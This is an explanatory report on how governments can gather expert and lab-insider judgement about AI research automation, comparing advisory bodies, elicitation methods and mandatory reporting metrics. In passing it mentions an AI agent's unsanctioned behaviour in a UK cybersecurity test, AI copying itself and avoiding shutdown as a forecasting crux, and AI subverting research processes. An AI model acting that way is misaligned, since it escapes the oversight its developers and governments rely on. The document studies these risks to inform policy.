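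The council has unusually few scientists. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, found only one university scientist, the physicist John Martinis, among the first 13 members. Almost all the members are current or former chief executives. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served were university scientists, five were heads of research or chief technology officers, and two were chief executives.

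The council has therefore lost company scientists as well as academics. A chief executive knows what the company is spending and why, but may know much less about which parts of an experiment still need a person. None of the first 13 members came from OpenAI or Anthropic, the two labs that have published the most detailed figures on automation.

Several members of the council have a clear conflict of interest because they will assess the risks of their own industry's products. They include Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who both signed the accord, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. Other members have run companies that sell chips or computing power to AI labs.

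The administration's stated purpose for the council fits its membership. Sacks, who co-chairs it, said it would recommend policies to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. The council can have up to 24 members, so the president could still appoint AI researchers. The council could also consult researchers who are not members.

Trump's AI task force says it will engage with AI developers, consumer and civil liberties groups, industry and law enforcement, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The list doesn't include universities.

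### Where companies testify or comment without voting

Congressional committees choose their own witnesses, who answer questions but have no vote. A committee can hear lab insiders and academics together, so that they can correct each other in public. In July 2023, for example, a Senate subcommittee heard Anthropic's Dario Amodei alongside two professors, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Hearings can also bring out facts that companies haven't published. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests asking company staff under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether any safety tests had results too embarrassing to publish. He would also ask Anthropic for its evidence on whether further recursive self-improvement is safe.

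Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, so they will choose the committee chairs from January. Hearings are weak mainly because they are short, and a well-prepared witness can use up the time without answering. Committees can follow up with written questions and subpoenas for documents, but only if a staff member knows enough to notice what is missing.

The EU used a more structured process to write its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code describes how companies can comply with parts of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The EU's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to draft the code. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment on the drafts, but the chairs decided what to change.

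Companies that build general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that this gave large companies privileged access. The argument for the workshops is that these companies would have to follow the code, and they know which measures are practical. The companies didn't get everything they wanted, since Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

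The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider when they assess systemic risks. But the code doesn't solve the problem of missing information, and it is one of the reporting rules that Chan and colleagues found inadequate.

### Where companies are kept out

Current lab employees can't join the EU's scientific panel, because the AI Act requires panel members to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The European Commission selects up to 60 members.

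The panel has more power than most advisory bodies. If it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send a formal alert to the AI Office. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model.

The obvious criticism of this rule is that it keeps out the people who know most about AI research automation. The panel's power to request information partly makes up for this, because a panel that can get company records has less need for company staff. But the panel needs grounds for suspicion before it sends an alert, and when models are deployed internally, most of the warning signs are inside the company. Lawyers have also questioned how far the Act covers models that a company uses only in its own work. Requiring labs to report routinely on automation would help the panel considerably.

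### Governments that employ their own experts

The US government's main AI testers work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center is part of the Commerce Department and tests models by agreement with AI companies. In May it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

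The US centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration also plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

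Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others argue that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. If the centre started publishing its test results again, outsiders could at least look for signs of interference.

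The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department. Its research leaders have included Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford professor. By hiring such people, a government gets some of the knowledge of both lab insiders and academics from staff who answer to ministers. Regularly testing new models helps keep the former insiders' knowledge current.

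The institute has no legal power to demand access to models, so it could come under pressure to avoid upsetting the companies it depends on. It does publish unwelcome results, however, such as an August 2026 report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its own cybersecurity tests.

On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Cabinet committees consist of ministers, so lab insiders and academics could advise this one but would not vote on it.

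### International panels

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The 40 members serve as individuals and must declare conflicts of interest, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The United States voted against the appointments in February 2026 and called the panel an overreach. The panel's supporters can reply that it only publishes assessments, which no government has to follow.

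The International AI Safety Report is older and more detailed. Bengio chairs it, the UK government publishes it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated advisers. Companies can comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. It summarises evidence without recommending policies. This makes it less useful to officials deciding what to do, but allows people who disagree about policy to work on it together.

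Its 93 named contributors in 2026 included people with very different expectations about AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell have warned that AI could cause human extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton have argued that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. The economist Daron Acemoglu has forecast that AI will have modest effects on productivity.

Some independent experts take part in several processes. Five of the 13 people who led the drafting of the EU code also contributed to the 2026 safety report: Bengio, Rishi Bommasani, Nuria Oliver, Daniel Privitera and Marietje Schaake. The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, six of whom also contributed to the safety report. Bengio worked on all three documents. This overlap is understandable, because few people have both the expertise and the time. But a government that treats the three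 documents as independent opinions counts some people more than once.

### China

China publishes much less about who advises its leaders on AI, but people from both companies and universities have addressed top leaders. In January 2025, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng spoke at a meeting that Premier Li Qiang held to gather comments on the government's annual work report. That April, Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured on AI to the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership.

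There seems to be no public record of what either group has told the leadership about AI research automation. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences contributed to the 2026 international safety report, but their participation doesn't show how much influence they have in Beijing.

### A paper by insiders and academics

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues got senior people from competing companies and well-known professors to agree on a text about AI research automation, something few official processes have attempted.

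| Affiliation | Authors |
|---|---|
| University, with no company post listed or reported | 11 |
| Nonprofit or think tank only | 6 |
| Company only | 3 |
| University and company | 2 |

The three company authors are OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. Two others, Anton Korinek and Dawn Song, hold both academic and company posts. The paper doesn't list Song's post at Meta, so anyone relying on the printed affiliations would wrongly conclude that nobody from Meta took part.

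No author lists a post at Google, xAI or any Chinese employer, although Hinton used to work at Google. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that all the authors wrote in a personal capacity, so even Pachocki's authorship doesn't commit OpenAI to anything.

The gap between personal and company positions soon became visible. The paper came out on September 28 and called for governments to see more of how labs automate their research. The next day, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed the White House accord, which doesn't mention the subject.

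Several prominent sceptics did not contribute to this paper. They include Narayanan, Kapoor and Acemoglu, who all contributed to the International AI Safety Report, and Yann LeCun of New York University, who has long argued that language models alone won't lead to human-level AI. They may have declined, or the organisers may not have asked them. The paper cites work by Kapoor and Narayanan on the reliability of AI agents, but being cited gave them no say over its conclusions.

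The people consulted work at a range of institutions, but their expectations seem to vary less. Samuel Hammond works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that sells no frontier models. Yet in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, published in November, he wrote that the technology was progressing "geometrically, with no signs of slowing". Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, also from nonprofits, had earlier written the Forethought analysis that found a software-driven explosion plausible.

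Some of the paper's evidence also comes from its own authors. For the claim that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion, it mainly cites a study that Davidson and Korinek wrote with two others. This doesn't make the study wrong, and the paper takes its estimates of the returns to research effort from other people. It also discusses the obstacles. A sceptical co-author might have accepted the paper's facts but objected to calling preparation urgent.

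The paper's policy positions are also broad enough that someone who wants strict limits and someone who mainly wants better data could both sign it. Most of its proposals are things that governments "should consider", and it describes the main question as whether and how public policy should govern decisions to train and deploy ever more capable systems.

Some of this caution is missing from shorter versions. The paper gives limits on how far capabilities can rise in a given period as one example of a requirement to consider, while the online summary by Chan and colleagues gives "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth" as an example of what policymakers should urgently prioritise. An official who read only the summary could easily overestimate how much the 22 authors had agreed on.

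The company authors supported measures that would cost their employers money and reduce their secrecy, such as mandatory reporting and outside evaluation before internal deployment. Their support is therefore more informative than another optimistic forecast would be. It counts against the objection, which a sceptic could raise, that the professors' names lend authority to claims that benefit the labs, because talk of an intelligence explosion makes the labs' products sound powerful. The paper also warns that badly designed rules could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

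Its main weakness as advice is that it presents only a joint view. It includes no individual estimates of how likely an intelligence explosion is, so a reader can't tell whether Pachocki and Hinton put the chance at 10% or 90%, or whether the insiders' answers differed from the academics'.

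## How can expert judgement be collected without hiding disagreement?

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting experts' judgements where data are insufficient. It can record who expected what, and why, which a joint text like the one by Chan and colleagues leaves out. Governments and scientists have used it for decades on questions such as volcanic eruptions, melting ice sheets and food poisoning. The methods differ a lot in how they treat an expert who disagrees with the rest.

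### What averaging hides

Suppose insiders put the chance of an intelligence explosion by 2035 at 80% and academics put it at 5%. The mean is 42.5%, but some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. They convert each probability to odds (4 to 1 and 1 to 19), multiply the two, take the square root and convert back, which gives about 31%. Nobody on the panel believes either figure, and both depend on who took part.

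| Way of combining the estimates | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the two groups | 42.5% |
| Geometric mean of the two groups' odds | 31% |
| Mean of 15 insiders and 5 academics | 61% |
| Mean of 5 insiders and 15 academics | 24% |
| Median of 11 insiders and 10 academics | 80% |
| Median of 10 insiders and 11 academics | 5% |

If a precaution were worth its cost only when the chance exceeded 35%, the choice of formula would decide the policy.

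An average is still useful to an official who has to set a budget today and needs a single number. If the official thinks each group is equally likely to be right, that number should be 42.5%. But the average alone doesn't show whether the advisers all said 42.5% or were split between 80% and 5%. If they were split, learning which group was right would move the estimate to 80% or 5%, so it would be worth paying for evidence that could settle the matter.

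An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that if new evidence leads every expert to multiply their odds by the same factor, the pooled odds change by that factor too. The mean of the probabilities lacks this property. However, the geometric mean gives more influence to whichever group is closer to certainty, which is why it comes out lower here.

Averaging experts' ranges can be worse than averaging their probability distributions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example in which one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either range and overlaps neither. If the numbers were years until AI could do all AI research, a government relying on that average would prepare for a date that both experts thought unlikely. Averaging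 the probability distributions avoids this because the result still covers both ranges.

Pooling expert estimates makes most sense when the experts agree on how a process works and their estimates scatter around a common centre, as they might for next quarter's benchmark scores. When estimates form clusters based on different reasons, a report to government should show each cluster separately, with its size and reasons. The report can also include a pooled figure if it gives the formula.

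### Interviews and surveys

Interviews preserve minority views well, because one transcript can contain an argument that nobody else thought of. In the study by Field and colleagues, four participants mentioned the length of tasks AI can complete as a way to track progress. The interviewers also gave everyone the same definitions when key terms first came up, so disputes about words were less likely to look like disputes about facts. But interviews produce few comparable numbers, and the researcher decides which quotations to print. They are most useful as a first step, to find out which questions to ask in a larger exercise.

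Surveys can show how common a view is if the organisers publish the full spread of answers, not just the median. But surveys rarely let respondents answer each other's arguments. Many also ask only for a best guess, which is risky. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) found that a few such guesses are so wrong that averaging more of them may not bring the result closer to a stable value.

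### Delphi and IDEA

In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, without talking to each other directly. A facilitator tells them how the others answered, and they answer again, often over several rounds. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* describes Delphi as a way of forcing agreement. That description fits the method's original aim better than current practice, since many organisers no longer seek consensus. But a dissenter who learns in every round that no one else agrees may still move their answer closer to the group's.

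Experts can agree and still be wrong. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, Burgman and colleagues) cites reviews in which Delphi estimates converged without necessarily improving. Feedback seems to help more when it includes people's reasons. Experts who don't talk directly may also not notice that they interpret a question differently, which would be a serious problem with a term as ambiguous as "recursive self-improvement".

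The IDEA protocol keeps Delphi's private estimates but adds a conversation. It has four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and gives a private first estimate.
2. Discuss: a facilitator shows the group all the estimates, and the experts compare evidence and clear up what the question means.
3. Estimate: each expert gives a second estimate, again in private.
4. Aggregate: an analyst combines the second estimates with a formula.

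To estimate a quantity, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. This format reduces overconfidence. The experts do not have to agree, and the organisers keep the answers from both rounds, so readers can see whether a dissenter changed their answers.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups, which forecast 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and turtle strandings. The groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and a second round of estimates improved both. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that the protocol has also helped groups predict which research findings would replicate,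 a task closer to judging AI research.

Hanea and colleagues used IDEA in a four-year forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, with 150 participants and 155 questions about world events. Accuracy improved on average after discussion, and people who took a more active part did better. But the study had no control group, so a second attempt might have improved accuracy even without discussion, and the active participants may simply have been more motivated. The researchers also found no reliable link between participants' confidence and their accuracy, so a witness who sounds much surer than the others is not necessarily more accurate.

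It is unclear how well these results would apply to AI labs. Hanea and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether discussion works as well when people want status or are guarding information. Lab employees have commercial secrets to guard, and many would be in discussions with competitors.

### Cooke's classical model

Cooke's classical model gives experts different weights according to how well they answer calibration questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each one, an expert gives a median and a 90% range. In the notation of Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, an expert's weight is proportional to:

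w = C × I if C ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

C is calibration, which measures whether the true answers fall where the expert's ranges imply they should. Out of 20 answers, about one should fall below the range, nine between its bottom and the median, nine between the median and its top, and one above it. C is the p-value from a test of whether the answers fit that pattern. I is informativeness, which is higher when the ranges are narrower. The cutoff, α, removes poorly calibrated experts, and the analyst chooses the value that gives the combined forecast the best score.

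For example, a cautious expert whose 20 answers split 2, 8, 9 and 1 has a calibration score of about 0.83. An overconfident expert whose answers split 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores about 0.006. Even if the overconfident expert were twice as informative, the cautious one would get about 99% of the weight. With a cutoff of 0.05, the overconfident expert would get no weight.

The model takes no account of how many people hold a view, so one dissenter with a good record can dominate the result while the views of a large majority with poor records disappear from it. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, two of the nine participants, both surgical residents, received 93% of the weight. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) reported that when the World Health Organization used the model to study food-borne disease,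 only four of 72 experts had calibration scores above 0.05. A government that used the model without publishing individual answers could hide more disagreement than a simple average would.

The early evidence for the model was weak. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the developers had judged it by its own scoring formula, on the same questions they had used to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues later set the weights on some questions and tested them on others. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies, with 530 experts in total.

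This answers half of the criticism, because the tests still used the model's own formula. The advantage also came from narrower ranges, not better calibration, since the average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable choice for a government that wants to see how uncertain its advisers are as a group. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) also reports Bolger and Rowe's objection that performance weights are themselves uncertain, a problem that equal weights avoid.

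### Which questions could test AI forecasters?

Calibration questions don't need answers that already exist. In *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, the answers could also become known later in the study, so short-term forecasts about AI would qualify. Past surveys could supply some too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, for example, checks one survey's forecasts against what happened. Several questions could be specific to AI research automation:

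| Possible question | Source of the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How often will OpenAI's agents complete four-to-eight-hour research tasks, according to its next report? | OpenAI | Its staff may already know |
| How long a software task will the best model complete with 80% reliability by June? | METR | The measurement is imprecise |
| How will expert reviewers score AI-written papers on unpublished research questions? | University researchers | There are few papers to score |
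| How much did AI speed up a team in an unpublished company trial? | A lab, under seal | It needs the lab's cooperation |

Insiders have an unfair advantage on questions about their own company. A good score might show only that they had read an internal report. When setting weights, the analyst should leave out insiders' answers about their own company, or use trials from labs with nobody on the panel.

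Many of the answers also depend on the pace of AI progress. If AI improves faster than almost everyone expected, many answers will be higher than the experts predicted, and even well-calibrated experts will look bad. In Calleo's simulations, the usual calibration test rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 related questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. Adding questions on chip supply, hiring and research spending would help, though these also depend partly on the pace of AI.

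Skill at forecasting short-term questions may not carry over to unprecedented events. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress. For instance, the experts expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but it happened in 2025. Their track records therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's view of extinction.

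Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether short-term accuracy predicts accuracy over even five to eight years. Judging who can forecast an intelligence explosion is harder still, because none has happened and nobody has a record of predicting one. Weighting experts by track record is worth trying for forecasts of next year's success rates, but equal weights within each group are easier to defend for the chance of an explosion.

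### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. Neither side had persuaded the other much in the 2022 tournament, and some readers suspected that participants hadn't engaged with each other's arguments for long enough.

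The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. It also recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. The groups differed by opinion, so the study provides little evidence about insiders and academics as such.

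For eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's view, then suggest cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change at least one side's mind. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The team turned 33 into ten-minute forecasting questions and four into questions that took about an hour each.

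The estimates changed little. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a lasting collapse of civilisation) by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to the newly released GPT-4, not to the debate.

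The strongest crux between the sceptical and concerned groups was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to reduce the gap between typical members of the two groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weaker cruxes. One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

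The project failed to bring the two groups to agreement, which isn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects clearly reported that anyone's beliefs had changed. The project was much better at describing the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. A government that learned this would know that another capability test was unlikely to settle the disagreement.

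The sample was small, and sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the work, compared with 31 for the concerned group. The forecasts were also about catastrophe rather than research automation, where the best cruxes may be different and easier to test.

### What "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" agreed on

A less formal collaboration did find agreement. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and transforms the world within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that change will be gradual. In November 2025, writers from both sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. The article grew out of the CSET workshop, where some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

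They agreed on 11 points. They expected that automating part of AI research would speed up progress, but not dramatically, because other parts would become the bottleneck. This would hold until "strong AGI", their term for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can. If strong AGI arrived within a decade, they thought the world would not be normal at all. They also expected AI to reach expert level on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but none would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

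Their policy views overlapped even more. They supported independent audits, whistleblower protection, and more technical expertise in government, and opposed letting today's AI systems control critical infrastructure. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one, even though only *AI 2027* expects self-improvement to cause an explosion.

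They still disagreed about most of what happens later. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. A date halfway between would fit neither account. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, discusses why a "middle ground" is hard to find. They conceded that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement was achieved. That could be a useful crux if someone specified what "achieved" means.

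The article is limited evidence of wider agreement, because its authors chose to take part and much of what they agreed on is too vague to check. For example, METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast could count for or against "not dramatically".

### Do balanced panels create false balance?

Giving two views equal space can make a weak one look as well supported as a strong one. A panel in 2026 that gave half its time to the claim that AI can't write most of a lab's code would mislead the public, because the evidence has refuted it. The evidence hasn't settled whether automation will cause an intelligence explosion, so it is reasonable to hear both sides on that question. Organisers should decide for each question whether to balance the views, and use records where they can to settle facts about the present.

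A balanced panel also can't show how common each view is. If organisers recruit 12 believers and 12 doubters, the panel will start out evenly split whether doubters make up half the field or a tenth of it. Journalists may still report that experts are evenly divided. Measuring how common each view is requires surveying a much wider sample, which the organisers could do while recruiting.

### A design for a government

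A government could combine the best parts of these methods in one exercise. The organisers would start with a long list of frontier-lab researchers and of academics with no company funding or second post. Everyone on it would answer one screening question:

> What is the probability that, in some 12-month period ending before January 1, 2032, at least one frontier lab's models will improve as much as they would have in five years at their average pace from March 2024 to October 2025?

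The organisers would publish all the answers by type of employer, to show how common each view was. They would then draw 24 people at random: six insiders and six academics who had answered 30% or more, and six of each who had answered below 30%. This would put both sceptical insiders and worried professors on the panel. If fewer than six sceptical insiders agreed to take part, the organisers would report that. In *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) advise recording why people decline, since their reasons may be related to their opinions. The researchers also warn that publication records and years of experience are poor predictors of accuracy, which is a good reason not to reserve seats for famous names.

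The panel would also need short-term questions precise enough to score. One could be:

> How fast will Anthropic's models improve between July and December 2027, as a multiple of their average pace from March 2024 to October 2025? The answer is the first central estimate METR publishes by June 30, 2028. If METR publishes none, the question is void.

Everyone would start from METR's October 2026 estimate of about two. Two specialists from outside the panel would check the wording. Each panel member would privately give a lowest and highest plausible value, a best estimate, a level of confidence and a short written reason. The organisers would not count Anthropic employees' answers towards their track records.

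Panel members would also say how METR's result would change their answer to the screening question. Suppose an insider answers 60%, and would move to 80% if METR's figure were at least three or to 40% if it were lower. An academic answers 10%, and would move to 30% or 5% in the same cases. A figure below three would narrow the gap between them from 50 points to 35, while a figure of three or more would leave the gap at 50 but triple the academic's estimate. This is a good crux because the government would learn something from either result, even though the two might still disagree.

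An independent facilitator would then circulate the estimates and reasons under code names. Panel members with opposing views would meet in pairs, and each would have to summarise the other's argument until the other accepted the summary. Everyone would then make a second estimate in private. Only the facilitator would know who made each one, so no employer could find out that an employee had disagreed with the company's position.

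The report would show both rounds for each of the four subgroups. With invented numbers, the answers to the screening question might look like this:

| Subgroup | First median | Second median | Range in second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders who began at 30% or more | 70% | 65% | 40–90% |
| Academics who began at 30% or more | 55% | 55% | 30–80% |
| Insiders who began below 30% | 20% | 25% | 5–40% |
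| Academics who began below 30% | 5% | 8% | 1–20% |

The average of the second-round medians is 38%, which isn't close to any of them. The table also shows far more disagreement among the insiders than between the two optimistic subgroups. The organisers chose people partly for their opinions, so combining the rows would not give a typical insider's or academic's view. The screening survey is the source to use for that.

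Any panel member could publish a dissent of up to 500 words, signed or anonymous, explaining what they think the main text got wrong and what evidence would change their mind. The government would have to print dissents in the same document and mention them in any summary, since officials often read only the summary.

Jiang and colleagues estimate that, for medical trials, preparing an elicitation takes two weeks to four months and running it takes two to six weeks. A government could therefore repeat the exercise every year. When METR's figure came out, the organisers would publish how close each subgroup's forecast was, and they could begin to test whether weights based on those scores improved the next year's short-term forecasts.

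## How can governments use insiders' knowledge without giving companies control?

A forecasting panel needs facts, and labs hold most of the facts about AI research automation. Governments can get these facts through at least six channels. Companies can influence most of the channels, but at different points, so they have a harder time hiding something from a government that uses several.

| Channel | What it can reveal | Who can filter it | How it fails |
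|---|---|---|---|
| Informal briefings | Early impressions and unfinished results | The company, which picks the speaker and the listener | Nobody can check the account, and the company can stop talking |
| Required reporting | Figures that officials can compare over time | Staff and lawyers who compile the figures | The rule asks for the wrong figures |
| Embedded auditors | Raw records and the reasoning of staff | The company, through limits on access and publication | The auditor comes to depend on the company's goodwill |
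| Protected whistleblowing | What managers want to hide | The whistleblower, who may know only one team | Few people come forward, and the law may not protect them |
| Staff secondments | How to read technical records | The secondee, who may expect to return to the company | Loyalty to the employer shapes the advice |
| Testimony by former insiders | How a lab makes decisions | Lawyers, through exit and secrecy agreements | The knowledge goes out of date |

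### Should disclosure be compulsory?

Informal briefings are the fastest way for governments to learn what insiders know. An engineer can tell an official that a model has started choosing its own experiments months before anyone has measured it. Toner and colleagues warned that strict disclosure duties could stop insiders from speaking this candidly. If a careless remark can lead to a fine, company lawyers will want to approve everything employees tell officials.

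That could well happen, but companies' informal openness is already unreliable. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). At the time, it was giving METR more internal data on research automation than any outsider had seen. The company was free to make both decisions, and governments outside the United States have little to bargain with.

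Companies also publish voluntary figures when it suits them. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's statistics on AI-written code were self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after the company filed to go public. A legal duty to report would set the date and definition in advance and make somebody answerable for errors, though the figures could still be inaccurate.

Aviation has used both compulsory and confidential reporting for decades. US airlines must report accidents. Since 1976, pilots have also been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes names before sharing what it learns. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly this way.

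A government could copy this by requiring every frontier lab to report a short list of facts, while a separate body with no power to punish takes confidential accounts from staff. The reporting requirement might still make some conversations more guarded, but it seems worthwhile because the labs that now volunteer the least would have to report something.

### Which figures to require

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics in March. The lead author, Alan Chan, also led the September paper on intelligence explosions. The proposals in the two papers cover four things that a government would most want to know:

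| Indicator | A figure that a lab could report | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | Share of research tasks that AI completes from a high-level prompt | Easy tasks may make up most of the total |
| Pace of progress | Yearly gain on a fixed index, including unreleased models | Indexes favour tasks that a computer can grade |
| Division of spending | Share of the research budget that goes to computing power rather than staff | Chip prices and salaries also change it |
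| Use of AI in high-stakes research decisions | Share of large training runs that AI chose or approved | Staff may sign off on AI's choices without understanding them |

Suppose a lab spends $8 billion on computing power for research and $2 billion on researchers. Its capital share, the part of spending that doesn't go to people, is 80%. If AI takes over more of the work, this share should rise. But if competition for the remaining researchers doubled their pay, it would fall to 67% even though automation had advanced. Officials would also need headcount to tell whether the share fell because of higher pay or because the lab was relying more on people.

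Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If AI made more of the high-stakes decisions while staff found more defects in AI-generated research, that would be worrying in a way that neither change would be alone.

Staff surveys take little effort but produce some of the weakest figures. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported a median threefold increase in their speed but only a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of their work. METR's own staff, who knew about earlier gaps between perceived and actual gains, reported the smallest increase in value of any subgroup.

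Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing tasks done with and without AI, but they have become harder to run. In METR (2026), an update on its trials, developers described avoiding tasks that they might have to do without AI. One said "my head's going to explode" from doing too much the old way. If developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most, the trial will underestimate AI's effect.

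Chan and colleagues suggest that labs confidentially report four metrics to governments: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts the research process, how labs distribute computing power, and the capital share. Governments could then publish combined figures for the industry. These would protect trade secrets, but with so few frontier labs they could hide the most important fact, that one lab is speeding up much more than the others. If one lab were moving at three times its old pace and three others hadn't changed, the average would be only 1.5 times the old pace. Officials should see each lab's figures even if the public sees only the combined ones.

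### What the law requires now

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. They must also send the office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

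The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a model helping with weapons or escaping its developer's control. A lab could comply by assessing these risks without stating how much of its research is done by AI.

The EU's code of practice explicitly covers the automation of AI research. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's systemic risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the underlying rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the reports are due when a model goes on the European market, which may be long after the company has started using it for its own research.

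New York and Illinois have also drawn up rules for frontier developers. METR's *Notes* includes a guide for lab staff on all four sets of rules, which suggests that a common reporting form would give companies fewer chances to tell different authorities different things.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

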